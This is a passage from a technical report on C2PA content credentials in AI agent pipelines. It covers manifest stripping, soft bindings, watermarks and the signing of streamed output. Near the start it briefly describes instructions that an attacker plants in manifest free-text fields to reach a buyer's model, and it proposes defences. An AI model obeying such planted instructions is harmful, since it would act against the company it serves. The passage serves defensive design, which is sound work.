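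The decision to order should therefore depend on authority from company A, such as a buyer's approval or a spending limit, which the software enforces outside the model. Company A might add provenance as a condition and refuse to order when the price is unsigned, but a signed price shouldn't be enough to trigger an order. After an attack, the signatures can still help investigators find where the instruction entered the chain.

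The text in the manifest needs the same caution. Titles, descriptions and notes from another company's model are free text, and an attacker with an ordinary signing tool can put an instruction there as easily as in a document. These fields will reach company A's model if its agent reads credentials through a tool and passes on the whole record. Company A's software should check the manifest first and give the model only the check results and fields that the task requires, marked as outside data.

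## How often credentials are stripped and where agents would lose them

A validator can check a signature only if it receives the manifest. Social platforms remove most manifests from uploaded files, and agent software converts, trims and repackages content in similar ways. Published tests often combine this loss with other failures, so the two need to be separated before the figures are applied to agents.

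### Four reasons for seeing no credentials

| Outcome | What happened | What an inspection of the file finds |
|---|---|---|
| Never signed | The program that made the file didn't add a manifest | No manifest |
| Removed | A later program dropped the manifest | No manifest |
| Kept but invalid | The content changed after signing, or the certificate expired | A manifest that fails validation |
| Kept but not shown | The website or app doesn't display the manifest | A valid manifest |

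Without the original file, nobody can tell a removed manifest from one that never existed.

A tester could easily confuse the two with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Its download button kept the credentials, but the browser's "Save as" command produced a copy without them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. A forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reported that OpenAI added credentials only to downloads without a visible watermark. Each finding comes from one person's quick test. If the second is right, anyone who uploaded a watermarked download and later found no manifest would be wrong to blame the platform.

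A platform can also cause two of these outcomes at once. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a news publication, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Such a platform might read a manifest at upload and then publish a copy without it.

### How ordinary processing causes these outcomes

A program re-encodes a photograph by decoding the file into pixels and writing a new file from them. The new file has no manifest if the program copies only the pixels, and an invalid one if it also copies the old manifest. Resizing has the same two outcomes, and the program can avoid both by signing a new manifest.

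Removing metadata does not change an image's pixels. A tool that deletes every metadata block in a JPEG also deletes the manifest. Removing only the location data keeps the manifest but may invalidate it.

A screenshot is a new file that the device makes from what is on the screen, so strictly speaking it belongs under "never signed", even if the picture on the screen had a manifest. A phone could sign its screenshots, but the signature would not show where the displayed picture came from.

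Credentials can be lost without any bad intent. In TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a Sony spokesperson says this can also happen when a file is exported or moved between systems that don't support the standard. In a separate test by Indicator, saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it stripped the metadata that many platforms use for their labels.

### Upload tests on social platforms

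In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that no platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open.

Indicator's audits instead measured whether platforms labelled AI content. In the first, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. For the second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the tester made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI in March 2026. The results depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

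Some of these failures began before upload. Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to the output of its own AI site. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Meta instead marks these files with a source-type field in their ordinary metadata. Instagram recognised some of them, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's, which suggests a platform can support the standard and still miss manifests from some programs.

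In the most recent test, on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms, with only the videos going to YouTube (*Drowning in AI Slop*, preprint, 2026). The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | AI content labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | AI content labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
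| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

Part of Instagram's large apparent improvement may come from the samples, because the two tests used different tools and files.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals had disappeared, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can detect. The researchers give no removal rate for manifests alone.

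The results for individual files show that a platform's label is poor evidence of whether a file had a manifest. Of the 17 files, 11 had a manifest that the public Content Credentials checking tool could read, four had other metadata, and two had only a visible watermark. By a count of those results, platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads with a readable manifest. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it didn't label either of OpenAI's two files, which both had manifests. YouTube labelled a video that had no machine-readable signal.

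### Credentials on news sites

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a crawl of news sites that had reached 6,845 images by 1 July 2026. Only 15, or 0.22%, had a manifest. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image. IPTC says this kind of mismatch typically happens when a content delivery network, which serves copies of a site's files from servers near its readers, re-encodes the picture. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own site, so the share on other sites was lower.

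A crawl like this sees only published copies. It can't show how many of the other 6,830 images once had a manifest.

PetaPixel's *Why No One Will Know That Viral Photo is Yours* reports that fewer than 1% of news images and videos include C2PA information. The article attributes this figure to the Reuters Institute but doesn't link to a report, and its author founded a company that offers a different way to trace photographs. IPTC's crawl is consistent with the figure for images, but both measure how common credentials are, not how often software removes them.

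### Why there is no single stripping rate

A stripping rate is the share of signed files that arrive without their manifests. The Washington Post's test comes closest to measuring this and found a loss on all eight platforms, but it used one video in one format. Indicator counted labels and IPTC counted published images, so an average of the three figures would have no clear meaning.

Another often-cited result is second-hand. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's technology review, says that AI Identifiers tested nine major platforms in June 2026 and found that only three ingested signed files automatically. The review doesn't name the platforms. Even a platform that ingests a signed file may publish it without the manifest.

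Practices also change quickly. According to The Washington Post, the version of Sora for developers added no credentials in October 2025. Eleven months later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found them in a Sora video made through OpenAI's developer site.

Based on these tests, a sender should expect a social platform to remove the original manifest. The tests don't cover email, file-sharing services or the APIs that companies use to exchange documents.

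TikTok comes closest to an exception, because it consistently put its own AI-label signals into the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded, and the Content Credentials tool could read them. YouTube did so in some files. TikTok also joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). But a new TikTok credential that labels a video as AI-made isn't a substitute for the original credential, which may also record the tool and the edits. Rijsbosch and colleagues don't say whether the new credential lists the original as an ingredient.

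A PetaPixel article suggests that platforms strip manifests to save storage. It estimates that manifests would take up 1.4 petabytes a day, based on 14 billion images uploaded daily and 100 kilobytes per manifest. This assumes that every image has a manifest, so the storage needed at present must be far lower.

### What California and the EU require

California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, requires large online platforms to make available any information indicating that AI generated or altered a piece of content. This duty appears to begin on 1 January 2027, although The Washington Post reported that it would begin in 2026. The bill also appears to forbid platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a recognised standard, where keeping it is technically feasible. Both points need checking against the statute.

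Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to add robust machine-readable marks to generated output. These can include metadata or watermarks. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. Guidelines from 2024 recommend that these labels remain when users reshare content. As Rijsbosch and colleagues describe these rules, none requires a platform to keep the original manifest.

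The AI Act might require a mark on company B's summary, but that wouldn't oblige company A's software to preserve the mark. A contract between the two companies seems a more reliable way to preserve it.

### Where an agent stack would lose a manifest

All the measurements above concern images and videos on websites and social platforms. The loss points below are inferred from the message formats and common ways of writing agent software, so they show where agents could lose credentials but not how often.

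| Loss point | Supplier example | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing a file to text | A program extracts the words from the finished PDF for a buyer's agent | Removed |
| Selecting message parts | Company A's software keeps the text of the summary and ignores the part containing the manifest | Removed |
| Cleaning Unicode | A filter deletes invisible characters or changes how the text stores an accented letter | Removed if the manifest is in the text, invalid if it is separate |
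| Truncating context | Software shortens the summary to fit the model's limit | Removed if the manifest is at the end, invalid if it is separate |
| Reserialising JSON | A library changes the spacing or key order of the order's arguments | Invalid, unless both sides hash canonical JSON |
| Dropping unknown fields | A gateway rebuilds the price result and leaves out `_meta` | Removed |
| Reporting to the user | Software checks the manifest, but the buyer's approval screen doesn't show the result | Kept but not shown |

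Most of these steps are harmless if the software validates the original first and keeps it, as it should when resizing the photograph. When it extracts text from the PDF, it should also store the validation result with the text, because the text has no manifest for a later program to check.

Truncation can remove credentials less obviously. Agents on long tasks often replace earlier messages with a short summary to free space in the model's context. The price result might become the sentence "C-40 costs €4.12". Even if the software has saved the signed result, it may have no record linking the sentence to that result. Storing the result's identifier next to the sentence would preserve the link.

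Gateways are harder for company A to control because another company may run them. Many gateways accept only fields on a fixed list, for good security reasons. A gateway that follows the protocol is more likely to pass on a manifest if it is in MCP's `_meta` or A2A's `metadata` than if it is in a new field.

A missing manifest is also harder to detect than an invalid one, because a changed summary produces a failure code, which can stop the agent, whereas removing the manifest produces none. Company A's software therefore needs a list of the sources that always sign, so it can raise an alarm when a manifest from one of them is missing.

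### A test for agent software

A test could begin with signed price results, summaries, photographs and PDFs, with unsigned copies as controls. Testers would send each item through common agent libraries and gateways at default settings, changing one component at a time. After every hop, they would compare the content and the manifest with the originals and record one of the four outcomes. They would also record whether the final user saw the result.

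If about 90% of manifests survive, a random sample of about 385 messages would estimate the survival rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. But software usually treats identical messages identically, so 385 copies of one price result might all keep their manifests or all lose them. Testing a wide range of messages and configurations is therefore more important than repeating the same test.

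### Survival over several hops

Small losses add up over a chain. Suppose each hop preserves 90% of manifests and the hops are independent, meaning that a loss at one doesn't affect the chance of a loss at another. After five hops, about 59% survive:

```text
0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9 = 0.59
```

To deliver 90% of manifests after five hops, each hop would have to preserve about 97.9%.

If each of five hops independently keeps 90% of manifests, about 59% survive the whole chain. Real hops may not be independent. If all five use the same library, and it always drops manifests from a type of message that makes up 10% of traffic, the other 90% will survive. Survival can also be lower than 59% if some hops lose more manifests than others. If four hops keep every manifest and one loses half, the average per hop is still 90%, but only 50% get through.

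Signing again at every hop saves the history after a lost manifest. It doesn't improve the chance of delivering the complete history, because one loss cuts off everything before it. In the independent example, the final recipient would get the full record 59% of the time and at least the latest manifest 90% of the time. If the agents only forwarded the original manifest, the recipient would get nothing 41% of the time.

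### What a missing manifest tells the recipient

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and its absence as uninformative. This is nearly true while few senders sign, but a missing manifest becomes more informative as more senders sign and fewer manifests are lost.

Suppose company A receives 10,000 price results, of which 500 are forgeries without a manifest. "Adoption" is the share of the 9,500 genuine results that the senders signed, and "survival" is the share of those signatures that arrive. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a result without a manifest is forged:

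```text
chance of forgery = forged without manifest
                    / (forged without manifest + genuine without manifest)
```

All the numbers are illustrative:

| Adoption | Survival | Genuine results without a manifest | Chance that a result without one is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 9,220 | 500 / 9,720 = 5.1% |
| 95% | 59% | 4,171 | 500 / 4,671 = 10.7% |
| 95% | 99% | 565 | 500 / 1,065 = 46.9% |

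Before company A looks for a manifest, the chance that the result is forged is 5%. If adoption is low, a missing manifest barely changes that chance. If adoption is high but many manifests are still lost in transit, a missing one only doubles it. If adoption is high and manifests arrive reliably, a missing one is a strong warning, although the result is still slightly more likely to be genuine than forged.

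The chance in the last row also depends on how common forgeries are. If only one result in 1,000 were forged, it would be about 1.7%, and rejecting every result without a manifest would mostly reject genuine prices.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that treating missing metadata as suspicious works only if people apply provenance tools to all content, in a fairly stable and centralised environment. Social media is far from meeting these conditions, but company A and its price tool could come close. Company A and the tool's operator can agree that the tool will sign every result, and they can test the path between their systems.

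Company A could treat unsigned content from elsewhere as Bruce MacCormack, chair of IPTC's provenance committee, suggests newsrooms treat footage. He told TV Technology that signed material from trusted sources can get an "express lane", while unsigned footage may need extra checks but isn't automatically suspicious. Similarly, an agent could use an unsigned price in a draft report but ask for confirmation before ordering. If the price tool normally signs its output, the agent should request the price again, preferably over a direct connection, because a gateway that removed the first manifest would probably remove the next one too.

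## Soft bindings that recover a lost manifest

When content arrives without its manifest, the recipient can sometimes use the content itself to find a copy of the manifest. C2PA calls the link that makes this possible a soft binding. It is either a fingerprint computed from the content's general features or an invisible watermark hidden in the content. Both can survive changes that break a hard binding. They were designed for media, though, and are much harder to apply to a price or an order than to a photograph.

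### From the content back to the manifest

The sender has to prepare before the manifest is lost. Suppose the supplier wants people to be able to trace its factory photograph after a website strips the manifest. Its editing program hides an identifier in the pixels as a watermark and records the same identifier in a soft binding assertion. The program then computes the hard binding and signs the manifest. The watermark has to come first because it changes the file's bytes. Finally, the program uploads a copy of the manifest to a repository. Using a fingerprint instead of a watermark leaves the photograph unchanged, but the repository has to store the fingerprint and search for similar ones.

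When company A's agent receives a copy without a manifest, its software reads the watermark and queries the repository. The values below are invented:

```text
GET /matches/byBinding?alg=com.example.mark.1&value=a3Jv...

{ "matches": [ { "manifestId": "urn:c2pa:52b7...",
                 "similarityScore": 96 } ] }

GET /manifests/urn:c2pa:52b7...
```

The first request names the watermarking algorithm, which should be on C2PA's public list, and gives the value the software read. The repository returns up to ten matches by default. The second request downloads the manifest store. The software then has to check the signature and decide whether the manifest belongs to this photograph.

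C2PA first published this interface as a proposal alongside version 2.1. The edition for version 2.2 added use cases, optional search hints and a way to search several repositories. A recipient that can't compute a fingerprint can upload the whole file instead, whether it is media, text or a PDF. Queries require authorisation, so an agent would need access rights at each repository it uses. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working version, in which software extracts an identifier from Adobe's TrustMark watermark and uses it to look up manifests.

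The recipient may not know which repository to query, so C2PA describes a shared index that maps each soft binding to a repository's address. The index is kept on a distributed ledger, a database that many parties maintain together. Company A and company B don't need the index because they can name a repository in their contract. Every query to a repository reveals to its operator which content somebody is checking.

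### Why a match is weaker than a hash

A matching hash shows that the bytes are the same. A matching fingerprint shows only that two pieces of content are similar, and a matching watermark shows only that the content contains a certain identifier. An attacker may be able to copy a watermark from one picture to another. C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint in the manifest so that software can detect a watermark copied to a different picture. This check wouldn't catch a small edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

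A lookup can also work correctly and return a false history. In one of C2PA's examples, an attacker makes the watermark in a journalist's recording unreadable, adds a new watermark and registers a new manifest under it. The listener's software finds the attacker's manifest, and the listener avoids being fooled only by noticing who signed it. An agent needs a rule for checking the signer. For example, Company A's software could accept a recovered manifest for the factory photograph only if it was signed with the supplier's certificate.

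C2PA defines the similarity score as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 is the strongest possible match, but doesn't specify how often a match with a score of 96 is wrong. Scores from different algorithms may not be comparable.

After the download, validation continues as usual, including the hard binding check. If a website recompressed the photograph, this check fails. Company A then has a signed record of some earlier version of the picture, but the record doesn't show what changed afterward.

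### Microsoft's 60 combinations

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft team (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a validator can conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They listed 60 combinations of results, such as a missing manifest with a readable watermark and a fingerprint that matches nothing. They assumed that a secure cloud service had made and signed the file, and that linked databases held the manifests, watermark identifiers and fingerprints.

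Only 20 of the 60 combinations gave high confidence, and all of them depended on a matching hard hash. In 16, the embedded manifest matched the file. In the other four, the embedded manifest was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored manifest that matched. The team listed possible outcomes without measuring how often each one occurs, so 20 in 60 isn't a success rate.

If the watermark leads to a manifest whose hash doesn't match, Young and colleagues rate the result as low confidence and recommend against showing it to people who might trust it too much. This limits the value of recovery on social platforms, which often re-encode what they publish.

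Agent messages may do better in this respect. A gateway that drops a metadata field often leaves the text unchanged, so a recovered manifest could still pass its hash check. The difficulty is finding the manifest.

One part of the study's classification seems too strict. In eight combinations, a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, yet the study labels this only a "possible match" and in several cases calls for human review. A matching cryptographic hash should prove the same thing however the software found the manifest. The combinations may look suspicious for another reason. An exact copy of a watermarked file should contain its watermark, but in these eight the watermark is unreadable or doesn't lead to a matching manifest.

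### A valid manifest that contradicts the watermark

Watermarks are used to label AI-made images as well as to recover manifests. Many image generators add such a label, and it can contradict the manifest.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced contradictions between images' manifests and their watermarks. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides 256 bits in the pixels. They signed one set of copies with an accurate manifest, which recorded that a model had created the image. They signed another set with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a program called PhotoEditor and omitted the digital source type. Both manifests had valid signatures.

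The researchers then submitted one image to the public Content Credentials checking tool, which doesn't look for watermarks. The tool labeled the image as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest and as edited by a person when it had the misleading one. In both cases, the only warning was about the researchers' home-made certificate.

To detect the contradiction, Nemecek and colleagues checked both signals together. Their software flagged an image if it had a valid manifest without an AI disclosure and the detector recovered more than 75% of the watermark's bits. They ran it on 3,500 files, made up of seven versions of each image:

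| Version | Average share of bits recovered | Lowest share | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark, no manifest | 50.2% | 41.0% | 500 of 500 |
| Watermark only | 99.9% | 97.3% | 500 of 500 |
| Watermark and honest manifest | 99.9% | 97.3% | 500 of 500 |
| Watermark and misleading manifest | 99.9% | 97.3% | 500 of 500 |
| The same, after JPEG compression | 99.8% | 97.3% | 500 of 500 |
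| The same, after a 10% crop | Not given | 90.2% | 500 of 500 |
| The same, after a simulated screenshot | Not given | 90.6% | 500 of 500 |

The perfect score comes from an easy test. The test used one strong watermark and included no signed photographs from real cameras. The researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, and nobody tried to remove the watermark.

They also say that the specification permits the misleading manifest. As printed, the manifest's only action is `c2pa.edited`, but version 2.3 requires the first action to be `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened`. This rule probably doesn't prevent the deception, because a dishonest signer could record the AI image as an opened file of unknown origin and then add the edit.

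A contradiction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud. Someone may have honestly edited an AI image in a program that couldn't detect its origin. An attacker could also add a forged AI watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it, and the joint check would flag that photograph too. Company A's agent could run the check on the factory photograph and send any contradiction to a person. The agent would need access to the right watermark detectors, but Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use a public detector to learn how to remove or forge the mark.

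### How much room a text has for a watermark

A text watermark usually influences a language model's choice of words. At each step, several words may be suitable, and a secret key makes some of them slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts how often the text uses the favored words. The key has no effect where only one word is possible.

Entropy measures this freedom. If the possible words have probabilities p, the entropy H in bits is:

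```text
H = - sum of ( p x log2(p) )

four equally likely words          H = 2 bits
one word at 99%, another at 1%     H = 0.08 bits
one possible word                  H = 0 bits
```

Suppose, for illustration, that company B's 300-word summary has 100 places where four words are equally likely and 200 where one word has a 99% probability. Its entropy is then 100 x 2 + 200 x 0.08, or about 216 bits. A detector that wrongly flags one unmarked text in a million needs about 20 bits, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. The summary therefore has enough room for a mark showing that a particular model wrote it.

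To recover the manifest, the watermark has to carry an identifier. The identifier of a C2PA manifest contains a 128-bit number, which would use more than half of the available freedom even if the watermark wasted none. Little would remain for error correction, and without it, a few edited words could make the identifier unreadable. A shorter identifier would fit more easily but would work only for a small repository.

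Now take the price result:

```json
{"unitPrice":4.12,"currency":"EUR"}
```

The tool can't hide a mark in the price or the currency without making the result wrong. It can only vary the order of the two fields and whether to include spaces, which gives four versions, or 2 bits. By chance, one unmarked result in four would look marked. Any library that rewrites the JSON would erase the mark, and canonical JSON would remove it by design. The part number and quantity in the order have the same problem.

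Even ordinary prose is hard to watermark reliably. According to Young and colleagues, paraphrasing can defeat every text watermarking method, and detection gets worse on short texts. They left text out of their main analysis partly for this reason. Agents also paraphrase routinely. If company A's model rewrites the summary for the report, it may remove the watermark unintentionally.

### Similar prices and similar fingerprints

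A fingerprint works even when the wording can't change, but it has to ignore small differences. Those differences usually come from compression in a photograph, while in a price a single digit may be all that matters.

The table compares the price result above with two others, character by character. This is a very simple fingerprint, chosen because anyone can check it by hand:

| Other result | Characters that match | Same price? |
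|---|---|---|
| `{"unitPrice":4.72,"currency":"EUR"}` | 34 of 35 (97%) | No |
| `{"currency":"EUR","unitPrice":4.12}` | 5 of 35 (14%) | Yes |

JSON with the wrong price looks almost identical to the original, but reordering the fields makes it look unrelated even when the price is right. A better method would parse the JSON and ignore field order, but it would also have to treat any changed value as a mismatch, which a hash of canonical JSON already does.

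Small changes are even harder to detect in longer texts. If someone changes "5 defects" to "8 defects" in a 2,000-character summary, 99.95% of the characters still match, which rounds to 100 in C2PA's whole-number similarity score.

A fingerprint can still help find a lost manifest for the summary if company A's software treats the results as candidates and checks each one's hard binding. Even a correct fingerprint of the price could return many manifests, because every part that costs €4.12 may have the same fingerprint.

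### Visible codes on screenshots

People also share agent output as pictures, for example by pasting a screenshot of an approved order into a support ticket. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tests ways to keep such a picture verifiable. Its system is a gateway that decides whether an agent may make a tool call. For each accepted user message, the gateway produces a receipt with a QR code containing identifiers, a hash of the message and an authentication tag made with a secret key.

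Kodathala compared the code with a detached signature on the file and three invisible watermarks, using 25 trials per method. The table shows the share of receipts that verified after five of the eight treatments:

| Method | Unchanged | Strong JPEG compression | Half size | Screenshot | 10% crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed QR code | 92% | 92% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Keyed frequency-based watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
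| blind-watermark library | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| invisible-watermark library | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Detached signature | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The QR code averaged 94% across all eight treatments. It did well because its corner patterns let a decoder find it after cropping or scaling, and its error correction can restore up to about 30% of the code. It scored 92% on unchanged files because verification failed on two of the 25 originals. All 25 verified at half size, so the decoding software seems a more likely cause than damage.

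These results don't show that watermarks in general fail on screenshots. Kodathala tested only older methods, not modern watermarks based on machine learning. Pixel Seal, one of these modern watermarks, survived a simulated screenshot and a 10% crop in all 500 of Nemecek and colleagues' images. The two studies' screenshot simulations may also have differed in difficulty.

The test didn't cover one weakness of the QR code. Someone could cut a genuine code out of one receipt and paste it onto a picture of a larger order, and the tag would still verify because it covers only the original message. To catch this, a person checking the receipt has to retrieve the original message and compare it with the picture. The receipt also uses a shared secret key, so the gateway's operator could forge a receipt, and an outside party can't verify it independently as it could a C2PA signature.

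Company A could print a QR code with the manifest's identifier on each page of the supplier report. A reader with only a screenshot could then find the manifest and, with permission, the original PDF.

### An identifier sent with the message

Agents can avoid most of these difficulties by sending the manifest's identifier openly. Hiding it makes sense for a photograph, where a visible code would spoil the picture and a website is likely to remove metadata. A JSON message has no appearance to protect. The price tool could return this:

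```json
{
  "unitPrice": 4.12,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "manifestId": "urn:c2pa:0d3b7c1e-52f4-4a86-9b1d-7e2c60f8a915"
}
```

The `manifestId` field is invented for this example, but C2PA's interface already lets software fetch a manifest by identifier. Company A's agent skips the search, so it has no similarity score to interpret. It downloads the manifest and checks its hash against the result. If an intermediary substitutes another manifest's identifier, the hash won't match.

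The identifier is 45 characters long, compared with perhaps 10 kilobytes for a whole manifest. Unlike a whole manifest, it can go inside the data the hash covers, because the tool can choose it before signing. This makes each result unique, so the results for two parts with the same price no longer have the same hash.

Intermediaries have to pass the identifier on, and its placement affects how likely they are to do so. An identifier in MCP's `_meta` field is no safer than a manifest there, because a gateway that drops the field loses either one. An identifier inside the result survives any gateway that forwards the data whole, even if the gateway changes the spacing, as long as both sides hash canonical JSON. The tool's declared output format has to allow the extra field. If an agent takes only the number from the result, its software should save the identifier with it rather than rely on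 a language model to copy such a long string.

The repository also needs to have the manifest before the recipient asks for it and give the recipient access. C2PA's guidance recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their stored manifests, so a manifest that was there in March may be gone by October. Company A should therefore download the manifest when the price arrives and keep a copy.

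An identifier is useful even if it doesn't lead to a manifest. If the identifier arrives but the repository returns "not found", company A's software can detect that a manifest is missing and stop the order.

C2PA describes a similar arrangement for a media company whose older programs strip manifests. The company puts an identifier in a watermark, stores the manifest in its own repository, and retrieves the manifest when the file leaves the old programs. The final program then records the recovered manifest as an ingredient. Company A could do this without a watermark when it sends the summary through a translation tool that returns only text. Its software can track which text it sent, so it can keep the identifier itself and name the original summary as an ingredient of the translation.

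## Signing streamed output piece by piece

A hard binding can't protect company A's agent if the agent acts on company B's summary while the text is still arriving. Live video has the same problem, and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification defines two methods for handling it. Both sign the stream in segments, the short pieces that a video player downloads one after another.

Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) gives the usual length of a video segment as one to ten seconds. Irdeto, a video security company, explains that C2PA's older method for long videos, the Merkle tree, needs the entire file. A broadcaster can't build one during a live interview because the rest of the video doesn't exist yet.

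### Two ways to sign live video

In the per-segment manifest method, every segment contains a complete manifest with its own claim signature and a hash of that segment. An assertion, `c2pa.livevideo.segment`, holds the stream's identifier, the segment's number and the identifier of the previous segment's manifest. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance (SVTA) publishes a code library for checking such streams. According to SVTA's *Manifest Box Validation*, the library compares the previous manifest's identifier, as given in the assertion, with the identifier of the last manifest it read, and reports a break in the chain if they differ.

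A viewer who joins midway can check the first segment they receive on its own. The library skips the comparison with the previous segment, which it doesn't have, and starts comparing at the next one. Each segment is linked to the previous one by an identifier, not a hash, so only the earlier segment's own signature can show whether its content was changed.

The Verifiable Segment Info method uses one manifest for many segments. A video stream begins with an initialization segment, which contains the settings a player needs but no picture or sound. The program puts the manifest there and signs it with its usual key. The manifest includes the public halves of one or more session keys, which are short-lived signing keys for this stream. Each later segment needs only a small message with its number, its hash, the manifest's identifier and a signature from a session key.

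In SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, the validator first confirms that each session key belongs to the manifest's signer and hasn't expired. It then checks each segment's signature, hash and number, and can report missing, duplicate or out-of-order segments. A viewer who joins midway downloads the initialization segment, which the player needs anyway, and can then check any segment. When a session key expires, the broadcaster must send a new initialization segment with fresh keys.

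Session keys would suit an agent's server. Company B could keep its long-term key in a separate signing service, use it once at the start of a summary, and sign the rest with a session key that expires minutes later. Video products allow longer lifetimes, such as the 24-hour default listed in *C2paSigningConfig*, the settings page for Norsk's live-video product.

Two weaknesses would matter more to an agent than to a viewer. If a segment has no C2PA message, SVTA's sample code skips the check and continues. An attacker could also insert an unsigned segment between segments 7 and 8 without leaving a gap in the numbering. Software should therefore reject any unsigned segment once a stream has started as signed.

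The other weakness is that an attacker can cut a stream short without being detected. A gap in the segment numbers becomes visible only when a later segment arrives, so a stream cut after segment 40 looks like a broadcast that ended there. None of the failure codes in SVTA's *Results and Error Codes* covers a missing ending.

### Measured sizes and signing times

*When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (Ramos-Chávez, Raad and colleagues, 2026) reports that session keys added 0.56% to the bandwidth in its prototype, compared with about 5% for per-segment manifests at video rates below 1.5 megabits per second. The 5% figure comes from earlier work by others, so the two may not have been measured under the same conditions.

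The timings come from a master's thesis written before version 2.3. Nys (2025), in *Design and Implementation of Content Provenance using C2PA Signatures in Live Streaming*, adapted C2PA's method for finished videos to a live stream and signed 100 pieces at each of several quality levels on a laptop. One version kept a single Merkle tree and extended it with each piece, another started a new tree after every eight pieces, and a "rolling hash" signed only the newest piece. The table shows the time to sign after a new piece arrived, with the figures for the single tree calculated from Nys's signing rates:

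| Average size of a piece | Single tree, at piece 100 | Trees of eight, slowest | Rolling hash, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 KB (audio) | 190 ms | 25 ms | 10.5 ms |
| 467 KB (HD video) | 1,220 ms | About 100 ms | 21.3 ms |
| 3,752 KB (4K video) | 7,700 ms | Up to 700 ms | 86.5 ms |

Signing with a single tree slows down because each piece contains some of the tree's hashes. A new piece changes those hashes, so the signer has to rewrite and republish every earlier piece. For 100 pieces, that means 5,050 uploads instead of 100. An agent couldn't work this way, since it can't revise text the recipient has already read.

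Several systems now sign live video. In April 2026, the German broadcaster WDR and two software companies showed a stream in which one company's software signed each segment and the other's checked it inside the player. Unified Streaming's *Verifiable Authenticity for Streaming Video* (2026) says the checks didn't interrupt playback but gives no latency figures. Haller describes a similar demonstration and warns that its design isn't ready for production.

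Streamplace, a live-streaming service, gives every one-second segment its own manifest. Its *How Signing Works* explains that the streamer sends a private key to the server, which signs on the streamer's behalf. Whoever runs the server could therefore sign anything in the streamer's name. In the FOSDEM conference talk *decentralized public broadcast with streamplace*, the speaker wished for a way to sign on the streamer's own computer.

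### Three designs for a four-part summary

None of this applies directly to text. The live-video chapter covers only the MP4 family of formats and excludes even some common video transports, according to *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (Morales Alastruey, 2026). An agent profile would have to define its own method for signing streamed text.

Suppose company B's summary arrives in four chunks:

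1. The plant passed its May audit.
2. The auditor recommends orders of up to 5,000 castings a month.
3. This depends on the repair of the second furnace.
4. The furnace was still out of service during the visit.

Company B could sign these chunks in three ways. In the formulas, c1 to c4 are the chunks, H is a hash function, k is the session key and id identifies the stream:

```text
Signature on every chunk
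  s1 = Sign(k, (id, 1, H(c1)))
  s2 = Sign(k, (id, 2, H(c2)))
  s3 = Sign(k, (id, 3, H(c3)))
  s4 = Sign(k, (id, 4, H(c4), final))

Hash chain
  h1 = H(id, c1)   h2 = H(h1, c2)   h3 = H(h2, c3)   h4 = H(h3, c4)
  s  = Sign(k, (h4, final))         plus, if wanted, signatures on h1 to h3

Merkle tree
  L1 = H(c1)   L2 = H(c2)   L3 = H(c3)   L4 = H(c4)
  P  = H(L1, L2)    Q = H(L3, L4)    R = H(P, Q)
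  s  = Sign(k, (id, 4 chunks, R))
```

If every chunk is signed, company A's software can verify both sentences as soon as chunk two arrives. The signed data must include the identifier. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a signed paragraph from last year's summary into this one. Ramos-Chávez and colleagues built a test framework for a similar attack on video, in which someone captures content and retransmits it in another live stream.

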